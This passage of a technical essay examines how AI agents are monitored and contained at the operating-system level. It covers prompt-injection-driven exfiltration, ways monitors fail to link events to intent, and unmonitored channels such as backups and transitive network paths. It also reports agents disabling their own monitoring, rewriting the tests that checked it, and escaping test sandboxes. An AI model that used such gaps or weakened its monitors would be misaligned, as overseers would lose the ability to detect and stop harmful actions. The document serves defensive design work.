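A monitor may be unable to determine an agent's purpose even with both the content the agent wrote and the user's request. Suppose the user asked the agent to stop customers complaining about being logged out, and the agent set a very long session timeout. It may have misjudged what is reasonable, or it may want to keep access to the accounts. The monitor could get the content from the disk and the request from the chat log, but the only direct statement of purpose is the agent's own account.

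### Rebuilding behaviour from audit logs

In the early 2000s, researchers used the term "semantic gap" to describe a problem in virtual machine introspection, which means monitoring a virtual machine from outside. They could read the machine's raw memory but had to work out which processes and files it represented. That problem at least has a correct answer, because the operating system in the virtual machine defines what each byte stands for.

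Security analysts face a harder version of this problem in audit logs, which record a machine's system calls. One desktop computer can produce over a million events a day. In *WATSON*, Zeng, Chua and colleagues (2021) tried to rebuild recognisable behaviours from such events without expert-written rules. In their opening example, an employee disguises a secret document as source code, runs a compiler on it and uploads it to a code repository, all with programs that the employee uses at work every day.

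WATSON first uses the context of events to learn what they have in common. For instance, a compiler gives its temporary files random names, but the same programs always create, read and delete them, so WATSON gives them similar vectors. It then follows data from file to file to find where one behaviour ends and another begins. Finally, it combines the events in each behaviour into a single vector and groups behaviours with similar vectors.

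The researchers tested WATSON on 17 ordinary routines and eight simulated attacks, in 5,280 sessions. Given one example of each behaviour, it recognised other instances with an average F1 score of 92.8%, a measure that combines the share of instances found with the share of matches that are correct. It missed four of the 80 malicious sessions and wrongly matched two of the 5,200 benign ones to an attack. It also often confused two routines that differed only in whether the user edited a file with `vim` or `vi`.

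This is good evidence that software can recover what someone did. However, the groups are unnamed, so an analyst has to look at an example from each and label it with an activity, such as "compile and upload". If the employee's job had been to publish that document, the data flow could have been the same. Agents that write their own tools also add to the analyst's work, because WATSON refers any behaviour that resembles nothing in its database to a person.

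### Linking an agent's actions to its conversation

An agent leaves a kind of evidence that the employee in that example doesn't. Before it acts, it exchanges text with its model about the task and the next step. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use this text to interpret system events. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An eBPF program attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses. It copies each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption.
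2. Another eBPF program records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a host. It keeps only events from the agent's process and the processes that descend from it.
3. A program outside the kernel links the two streams. It checks which process acted, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and whether a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the system call.
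4. A second language model reads the linked record in the role of a security analyst. It explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

The AgentSight paper reports three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server, in what looked like a build step. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. In the second case, AgentSight found an agent repeating the same faulty search call without learning from the error. In the third, the record showed six coding agents on a shared task delaying one another by locking shared files.

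AgentSight slowed three coding workloads by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, with three runs of each. Bao and colleagues later measured 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar work with a newer agent, so the overhead seems low. AgentSight's accuracy is much less clear, because three cases are too few to establish a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The analysis also runs separately from the agent's work, so it explains uploads without stopping them.

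AgentSight can fail to link an event to the model exchange that led to it. For example, if an agent writes a script and schedules it to run in an hour, the system's scheduler starts the script. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent's process, so AgentSight's filter drops the event. The half-second window has also closed by then. Bao and colleagues address this by giving each exchange with the model an identifier and storing it in the kernel's records of the files and connections the agent touches. A process that later opens one of those files picks up the identifier, regardless of what started the process.

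Bao and colleagues' system traced each of two test cases back to the exchange that caused it. One was a scheduled job, and the other was an instruction that one session left in a project file for a later session to follow. The system slowed work by 4.5 to 8.0%. The claim that AgentSight would have missed both cases is inferred from AgentSight's design, since Bao and colleagues leave a direct comparison to future work. They also haven't measured how often their system makes false links or misses real ones. Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden also follows influence through files, but it doesn't try to infer intent, and they leave the connection to natural-language instructions for later.

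### When the stated reason is wrong

Even a perfect link between a text and an action shows only that the text came first. If the text is an honest and accurate plan, it explains the action. But an agent that has picked up a hidden instruction may sincerely describe uploading user accounts as part of the build. Agents can also misreport on purpose. *Towards an Agent Operating System* lists fabricating success and suppressing evidence of failure among the things capable agents can do under pressure.

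In AgentSight's first case, the actions looked like part of the build, but the second model reached the right conclusion because they conflicted with the task. The user's request is therefore more useful captured evidence than the agent's explanation, provided the monitor can tell the request apart from the rest of the prompt. Giving the explanation to the monitor also gives the agent a way to influence it. In experiments on coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a permission monitor based on a language model receives text that the agent controls.

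Joos and Pradel provide the best measurements of a monitor that uses stated reasons to make decisions. When their system's fixed list doesn't settle whether to allow a system call, a language model judges it from the user's task, the current tool call, the requested operation and the agent's stated reason. The model doesn't receive tool output, through which hostile text often arrives. It has instructions to refuse unsafe operations however necessary they seem, and to require more certainty about safety when the need for an operation is unclear.

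The same operation can get different verdicts depending on the task. A write to the shell's startup file is necessary if the task is to add a folder to the list where the shell looks for programs, but it has no good explanation if the task is to update a project's description.

In Joos and Pradel's tests, 14.12% of attacks succeeded when the attacker's text was in the task description and 7.06% when the attack was hidden in a tool or the project's code. A plausible justification therefore seems to help an attacker, but mostly with actions that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The model refused when a planted script, which the task called a mandatory check, tried to overwrite cloud credentials. Joos and Pradel didn't test the system without the agent's stated reasons, so it's unknown how much those reasons contribute to its good decisions.

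A remaining weakness is that the judging model receives the name of a file but not what the agent writes to it. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's startup file succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model the text, which it would then have to understand, as it would with `SESSION_HOURS = 99`.

Joos and Pradel's comparisons also show why a monitor needs both kinds of information. Another defence, which checked each tool call against a plan for the task, let 83.53% of attacks succeed because most of the harmful operations never appeared in the conversation. When Joos and Pradel kept only the fixed list of permitted operations and refused everything else, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks instead of 72.94%.

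### An allowlist for each run of a tool

One way to account for intent is to enforce rules at system calls but use information about the task to decide which calls to permit. Zou and colleagues propose this in AgentKernel, a design from September 2026. They argue that checks on declared intent are easy to bypass because a tool's code can do more than its description suggests, and that checks on system calls can't distinguish a legitimate write from one prompted by poisoned memory. Their design therefore uses the check on declared intent to set the limits that the system-call check enforces.

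Each tool comes with a manifest, a structured declaration of the files, network access and other resources it needs. Before the tool runs, fixed rules compare the manifest with the agent's own permissions. A language model may also judge whether an ambiguous or high-impact action fits the user's goal. The permissions that remain are an intersection:

```
permitted = developer's limits ∩ operator's limits ∩ limits for this context
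```

A privileged program turns the result into a list of file paths and network addresses and loads the list into the kernel through eBPF. The list applies to the tool and every process it starts. Afterwards, another component compares the trace with the agent's stated plan and reports missing steps, extra steps and actions that the agent claimed but never performed.

A list of permitted files for each run would suit `publish` well. Suppose the developer lets the tool read the whole project, the operator lets it send files to `files.example.com`, and the current task concerns only sales figures. The list for this run could include `sales.csv` and leave out `customers.csv`, so the attempt to bundle the customer records would fail. The same tool would get a different list for a different task, which makes it safer to reuse old tools.

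A list of permitted files wouldn't help with the session limit, because a task to correct the setting needs write access to `src/settings.py` and the list can't distinguish a value of 12 from 99. Comparing the trace with the agent's plan could reveal that the agent never ran the tests it claimed to have run, but it wouldn't expose a false reason for a real edit, since the edit would still appear in the trace as described.

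Zou and colleagues leave open who should write the permission manifests and how anyone would check a manifest against what a tool does. An agent that writes its own tool will probably write the manifest too. The intersection limits the damage, because the tool can't get permissions beyond what the developer and operator allow. But the agent can still request everything up to that limit, which makes the list no tighter than a fixed one.

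AgentKernel is a design proposal. Zou and colleagues say that measurements of its speed and security under realistic workloads are pending, and they have deferred machine-checked proofs. They also need to explain more precisely their claim that no process can make a system call outside its list. They describe a program that monitors processes and pauses those that violate the list, but the claim would hold only if the system checked each call before it took effect.

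### Replacing general-purpose calls

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that system calls are the wrong boundary for agents. A user authorises a task, such as summarising a project's results, but the operating system grants abilities such as reading files, opening connections and starting programs. Each ability is neutral alone, but together they let a compromised agent do almost anything. A monitor then has to infer the task from operations that were not designed to express it.

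The June 2026 design permanently removes `open`, `read`, `write`, `connect`, `execve` and seven other familiar calls from the agent's environment. It replaces them with 28 operations in six families, including `ReadDeclaredDoc`, `FetchJSON`, `UploadArtifact`, `ApplyPatch`, `RunUnitTest` and `RequestHumanApproval`.

Before it starts, the agent submits a manifest of the documents, web domains, tools and recipients it needs. The system builds an environment containing only the declared operations. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the agent has no network function to call. During the run, a trusted layer checks each request against the manifest, the labels on the data and the remaining budget. A separate gateway holds the passwords and performs the requested action.

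A record of the edit to the session limit would be much easier to read:

```
ReadDeclaredDoc(src/settings.py)
ApplyPatch(src/settings.py)
RunUnitTest
```

When a log names each operation, an auditor can recognise a code change followed by a test without inferring it from file operations. But a repair and an act of sabotage can still produce identical log entries, because an operation's name identifies the kind of action, not its purpose.

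Zhao and colleagues accept that no program can determine the intent of arbitrary code. They use "intent drift" for a mismatch between an agent's manifest and what it is trying to do, and they aim to make it hard for an agent to carry out an undeclared intention. Permitted operations can still leak information in combination, so their system, like Tether, needs information-flow tracking.

### Does the original problem come back?

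Rules based on tool names failed because the agent kept adding tools. An interface made of meaningful operations could have the same weakness, because tasks also keep changing.

Many new tools wouldn't require any change to the list. An agent in AgenticOS can compute within its own environment, so it could write a parser for library records and use it on documents it has permission to read. The list does have to change when a task needs a new kind of effect. For example, it includes `PythonCompile` but no equivalent for Rust or Go, so someone has to add one before an agent can compile a project in either language.

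AgenticOS has a procedure for adding what it calls Skills. An agent may draft a Skill, along with its manifest and tests, in a separate development environment. The system then analyses the code for forbidden calls and undeclared effects. The Skill also needs tests and evidence that the code matches its declared intent. After approval, it is signed and added to the system's library, and only then can an agent request it in a manifest.

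The worst feature of the original problem was that `publish` bypassed the check on `upload_file` without an error message. An unregistered Skill can't run, so the operator finds out when work stops. But the review still takes time. Live-SWE-agent made more than three tools per issue, and even if only a few needed a new kind of effect, an agent would sometimes have to wait for approval partway through a task.

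Designers could shorten the queue by making each operation more general. A single operation for running any program would cover Python, Rust and Go, but an auditor would learn very little from its name, and it would give the agent back much of the power that the design took away. `RunUnitTest` is already close to such an operation, because a test is code that the agent may have written. Unless the test runs under the same restrictions, it can do things that are not on the short list.

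Programs written for ordinary system calls also can't run unmodified in the agent's environment, so Zhao and colleagues propose moving capabilities across gradually. Each request may pass through several protected layers, which they expect to be slower than an ordinary system call. They give no measurements because AgenticOS is a conceptual architecture without a tested implementation.

### Stability against legibility

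Text editors, databases and compilers have used `write` for half a century because it carries no information about what any of these programs is for. An operation such as `RunUnitTest` does carry that information, which makes it legible but also limits it to fewer tasks. Designers can't fully avoid this tradeoff between legibility and generality. A robot's joint commands are also stable, and they don't show whether the hand is holding a sponge or a knife.

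| Approach | What forces a revision | What a record adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls alone | Kernel updates | Programs, files and addresses | Many working monitors |
| Links to the conversation, as in Zheng and colleagues and Bao and colleagues | Also changes to encryption libraries or message formats | The text that preceded an action | Measured overhead, five cases, no error rates |
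| A model that judges calls, as in Joos and Pradel | Also changes to the judging model | The task and the agent's stated reason | 340 attacks and 85 tasks without an attack |
| An allowlist for each run, as in Zou and colleagues | Also each new tool's manifest | A comparison with declared needs | Design proposal |
| Operations declared by intent, as in Zhao and colleagues | Each new kind of effect | The kind of action | Design proposal |

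Legible interfaces can become stable once people agree on them, but agreement can take years. *Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that POSIX, the standard behind Unix-style system calls, took a decade of research, and that Kubernetes took years of debate. Agents have dozens of competing frameworks and no agreed set of basic operations. An operator who adopts one vendor's vocabulary now should expect to rewrite rules when that vocabulary changes. The paper also notes that Kubernetes was built on top of the operating system's protections and didn't replace them. This modestly supports adding a layer above system calls that describes what actions mean, while keeping the checks on the calls themselves.

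An operator can safely combine the two layers if the layer that interprets meaning can only narrow what the lower layer permits. Then a mistaken judgement or a false reason can't allow anything that a fixed rule forbids. Joos and Pradel's system supports this because a deny entry in its fixed list overrides the model's approval. The default list has no deny entries, so the operator would have to add one for `customers.csv`.

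No arrangement of these layers can show whether the session limit is right, because the agent needs to edit that file and both numbers are valid. The company needs either a test that fails when the limit exceeds 12 hours, kept where the agent can't change it, or a reviewer who reads the edit before it goes live.

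## Effects that do not pass through the monitored interface

The edit to the session limit reached the monitor, but other effects never do. Suppose the company's kernel monitor covers the agent and every process it starts, and blocks their outside connections after any of them reads `customers.csv`. The `publish` tool saves `bundle.zip` in the sales team's shared folder, where reports normally go. A backup program that an administrator installed two years ago copies that folder to an online storage service every night. The customer records leave the machine even though no monitored process has sent anything.

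The assumption that failed here is complete mediation, which means that every relevant effect passes through the monitor first. Whether it holds is a factual question about a particular machine and its settings, so it needs evidence. People who know their own systems well wrongly assume it holds, as Son did with Anima OS.

### Four ways for the claim to be false

In the backup example, the effect travels through a channel that isn't monitored. An engineer who thinks of a leak as a network event can easily overlook files that other programs act on, messages between programs on the same machine, and shared memory. An agent can use these channels without looking for a gap in the monitoring.

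A permitted service can also act on the agent's behalf. For example, an internal server that supplies software packages may fetch them from the internet over its own connection. The agent's monitor records only an allowed request to an internal address, because the fetch happens on another machine with the server's rights. Open-ended endpoints make this easier, but a service with few functions can also allow it if it has a flaw. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, raised the same problem for emergency response, where isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and connected services.

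The agent may gain rights at or below the monitor's level in the system. An agent with administrator rights can unload an eBPF program, and one that controls the kernel can mislead any monitor inside it. The coverage claim for a kernel monitor therefore depends on the kernel having no flaw that the agent could find and exploit.

Finally, someone, possibly the agent itself, can change the configuration. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work took routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that watched for misbehaviour. One agent removed the monitor from a program and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required its absence. OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent that was still being monitored launched a new workload with monitoring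 off.

People also make such mistakes. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recalls that some of Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

### A coverage statement that someone can check

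"The agent runs in a sandbox" is too vague to test. A better statement lists the channels, what closes each one, and which ones stay open. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) provides a good model, though it is about a different failure.

Agent frameworks, the software libraries for building agents, often have an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it. Khan tested six frameworks, five of which had such a gate. In all five, the gate paused only one branch of the agent's work, although operators naturally assume that nothing sensitive happens during the wait. If the agent had started another action in the same step, such as sending an email, that action went ahead, and a later rejection couldn't undo it. In tests with real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is probably rarer in everyday work, because models on a customer-service benchmark mostly took consequential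 actions one at a time.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each tool action before it runs. It holds an action until a person decides, and it refuses actions that the person rejected, repeats that occur when the framework reruns a step, and anything from a cancelled run. None of the 1,200 comparison runs that used the gate leaked. The guarantee depends on every operation with an outside effect waiting for the gate's release, a condition Khan calls "the reference-monitor obligation, not a theorem".

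The simplest way to meet the condition is to route every tool through a wrapper, which takes 22 lines of Python. The wrapper doesn't cover tools that a developer forgets to wrap or that the agent writes for itself, like `publish`. Khan also wrote a program that searches source code for unwrapped calls, but it can't follow calls chosen at run time or inspect other companies' code.

Khan therefore built two routes that rely on the kernel. One puts the tool's process in a private network where the gate is the only reachable destination. The other attaches eBPF programs to a group of processes and refuses any attempt to connect or send to an address other than the gate's. (Khan suggests blocking io_uring as well, in case a kernel lets it bypass those checks.) A third measure, a seccomp profile that denies by default, covers local channels:

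| Channel | Private network | eBPF checks | Added seccomp profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | Reaches only the gate | Reaches only the gate | Reaches only the gate |
| Files that other programs act on | Not covered | Not covered | Refuses writes |
| Local messages between processes | Not covered | Not covered | Refuses |
| Shared memory | Not covered | Not covered | Refuses |

With wrappers alone, a tool that someone forgot to wrap fails open, so its effect goes ahead and nobody notices. Either network route would make it fail closed. The first time `publish` tried to reach `files.example.com`, it would get a network error, and the operator would hear about a broken tool instead of a leak. But neither route would have stopped the nightly backup, because in that case `publish` only wrote a file.

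The seccomp profile would have stopped the original leak. Khan tested it with a stand-in tool that tried each of the three local channels. All three attempts worked without the profile and none worked with it. This is good evidence that the profile refuses those operations, but the list of local channels may still be incomplete. The profile also refuses all file writes, which most tools need, so Khan used Landlock to allow writes only in one working folder. No other program should copy or act on that folder. If the backup program includes it, the original leak can happen again.

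Khan also states that the design assumes the gate is trustworthy, the tool does not gain higher privileges or exploit a kernel flaw, and the person approving actions is not compromised. Both network routes work only on Linux. On other systems, an operator has to use wrappers or that system's own sandbox, which Khan didn't test. An action with several outside steps, such as reserving a payment and then collecting it, needs a separate request to the gate for each step.

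OpenAI publishes a similar statement for developers whose software uses its models. For the models it covers, OpenAI's misalignment monitoring watches all requests made through one programming interface, the Responses API. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the request uses one of three listed ways of preserving context, and otherwise it can only send an alert. It doesn't cover requests made through another interface, Chat Completions. Developers can use this statement to tell whether a particular agent is monitored and whether the monitoring can stop it automatically.

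### Closing the indirect routes

During security evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models without direct internet access reached systems outside their test environment, including another company's. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report draws lessons that apply to anyone who relies on a network boundary.

The main one concerns what OpenAI calls transitive paths. In this sketch, an arrow means that one system can send requests to the next:

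```
workload → package server → internet
```

The workload here complies with a rule against direct internet access because it has no direct connection to the internet, but there is still a path through other services. To rule out such paths, an engineer has to follow the connections through every service the workload can reach, assume that the agent might take control of each one, and count that service's connections as the agent's own. This makes the list of routes much longer, and the list changes whenever someone gives one of those services a new connection, even if nobody changes the agent's sandbox. OpenAI mentions that such paths can arise through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

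OpenAI has responded by limiting outbound access to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed internet access, directly or through another system, and can use only a cached service that specific tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. For example, a workload can't reach the internet through a package server that has no internet connection.

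Another lesson is that a workload must not be able to change its own network boundary. If the agent, or a service it has compromised, can edit the firewall's rules or create a new gateway, it can bypass the boundary. OpenAI now enforces the restrictions with network gateways and separate firewalls, and is adding controls meant to stop workloads from altering them or opening new outbound paths.

OpenAI also wants each protection to have an independent backup. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster. Independence matters more than the number of layers. Two layers that each fail against 1% of attempts will both fail against only 0.01% if their failures are independent. But if both take their rules from the same settings file, one error there can disable both, and the share of attempts that get past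 both may be close to 1%.

According to OpenAI, agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them at the same time. This is a little optimistic, because an agent that can leave files or stolen access behind for a later run could defeat the controls one by one. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists single-use infrastructure among them. Discarding the machine after each run removes much of what an agent could build on, provided the agent couldn't store anything in a shared service.

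In September 2026, soon after OpenAI hardened the boundary, an agent in training reached a public online service by a route that OpenAI's filters hadn't closed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the change. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

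An alert reached a reviewer, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and replaced the open route with a list of permitted uses. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. This was a disruptive response to a small leak, but a reasonable one, because the argument for running those models had depended on the assumption that failed.

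### Making the claim easier to defend

Adding channels to a list cannot prove that the list is complete, but an engineer can design the system so that the claim of completeness depends on fewer assumptions.

A system call filter should deny by default, so that an operation that someone forgot to list breaks a tool instead of causing a leak. The agencies' practices recommend the same for networks, with a strict list of allowed destinations and a monitored gateway for all remaining traffic. But a default-deny rule can block only what reaches the check, and the backup program's connection would never have gone through the agent's gateway.

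Removing a capability is a stronger safeguard than monitoring it. A virtual machine without a network device needs no rule about network addresses, and an agent without a password for the customer database needs no monitor on its queries. Each removal deletes a line from the coverage statement and the tests for that line. But it also prevents work that depends on the capability. OpenAI gave its test workloads package access because some of the tasks needed it. An operator who removes a service has to replace what it provided with something safer, such as a fixed set of packages copied in before the run starts.

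Where the agent must keep a capability, designers can place the monitor further from the agent. An agent that compromises its own kernel also compromises any monitor running there. If the monitor runs on the host of a virtual machine, an agent that gains full control inside the machine still has to get through the host's much narrower interface. A firewall on a separate device doesn't share a kernel with the agent. In a robot, a speed limit built into the motor's electronics holds regardless of what the software commands.

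A more distant monitor also has less information. The firewall can't read encrypted packets, and the motor's electronics can't detect whether the motor is moving a sponge or a knife. The remote monitor therefore suits a few coarse rules that must never fail, while the monitor in the kernel can enforce the detailed ones. The two monitors also form fairly independent layers.

Some evidence should come from places the agent doesn't write to. The TechRadar piece criticises the agencies' practices because they list monitoring at the model, its scaffold, the host and the network but omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Its author's company sells security services, but the point is sound. The online storage service in the backup example has its own log of the upload, and comparing that log with the monitor's trace would reveal an effect the monitor missed. This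 would happen only after the records had left, so the comparison can find gaps but can't block the upload.

### Testing again after each change

"It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," according to OpenAI's technical report. An invariant here is a condition that must always hold, such as "this workload can't reach the internet". OpenAI notes that gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Nobody reviews the combined effect of these changes because no single one looks like a security decision.

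Each line of a coverage statement can become a test, which makes the check easier to repeat. For every channel that the statement lists as closed, a program in the agent's position attempts a harmless operation and confirms that the system refuses it. For the gate, it confirms that a permitted operation still goes through. A test can pass for the wrong reason, for instance if a misspelled path makes the write fail. Before testing the working folder, Khan's Landlock test sets up a rule that permits no writes and confirms that the kernel refuses one. If Landlock isn't active, the test stops there and can't report a false success.

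These tests should run after a kernel update, a change to a firewall or an account's rights, a new connection for any service the agent can reach, or a new device. A new script doesn't normally require them, but a tool that comes with a background service, its own credentials or a new connection to another company does, because it changes the platform.

The agent also must not be able to edit the tests. In the case of the removed monitor, anyone who checked only the test results would have seen a pass. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now plans to require a safety case for monitoring in every category of workload and to terminate workloads that don't meet the requirement. Enforcing it when a workload starts is a good approach because it also covers workloads that agents launch.

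The three US agencies recommend a similar check after an incident. Before agents resume work, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, lists of permitted destinations and shutdown mechanisms all function, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Past failures can also be used to test safeguards. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. Such replays can show that a fix works on known cases, but they provide little evidence about routes that no agent has tried yet.

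### What a more capable agent changes

Let R be the set of routes by which an effect could bypass the monitor, including flaws that nobody has discovered. R depends on the machine, its services and its settings. Complete mediation means that R is empty. If R is empty, the induction proof applies to every agent, however capable.

Suppose an operator runs agent A 3,000 times and observes no bypass. With 95% confidence, A's true bypass rate is below about 0.1% per run. Either no bypass routes exist, or some exist that A hardly ever finds. The difference may not matter much for A, but it matters a great deal for a more capable agent B. B's bypass rate is still zero if no routes exist, but it could be 5% or 50% if there is a route that B can find. The 3,000 runs can't distinguish these cases, so the operator should have less confidence in the boundary when B is deployed, even though no setting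 has changed.

A test confirming that the kernel refuses connections to any address except the gate's gives the same result whichever agent is installed, so it stays valid until the platform changes. A new model most weakens the evidence from earlier agents that tried to get out and failed, along with any assumption that a known weakness is too hard to exploit.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside researchers who studied the July incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. If their motives are the same, she says, they will search hard for holes. She concludes that developers need to train models that aren't inclined to cheat on tests and the industry needs common rules.

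Her argument is strongest for large systems with many shared services, where R is almost certainly not empty. It is weaker where an operator has removed the routes, since even a better agent can't use a network device that doesn't exist. But most useful agents need some connections, so few operators can rely on removal alone.

OpenAI wants its tests to improve along with the agents. It started with its existing security teams and processes, but it is building tools that use its own models to look for ways to break the boundary, and it wants this testing to become continuous. A tester weaker than the agent it stands in for would leave the same doubt as agent A's clean record. Because a strong enough tester may get out during the test, the US agencies advise operators to use AI systems for such attacks only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.
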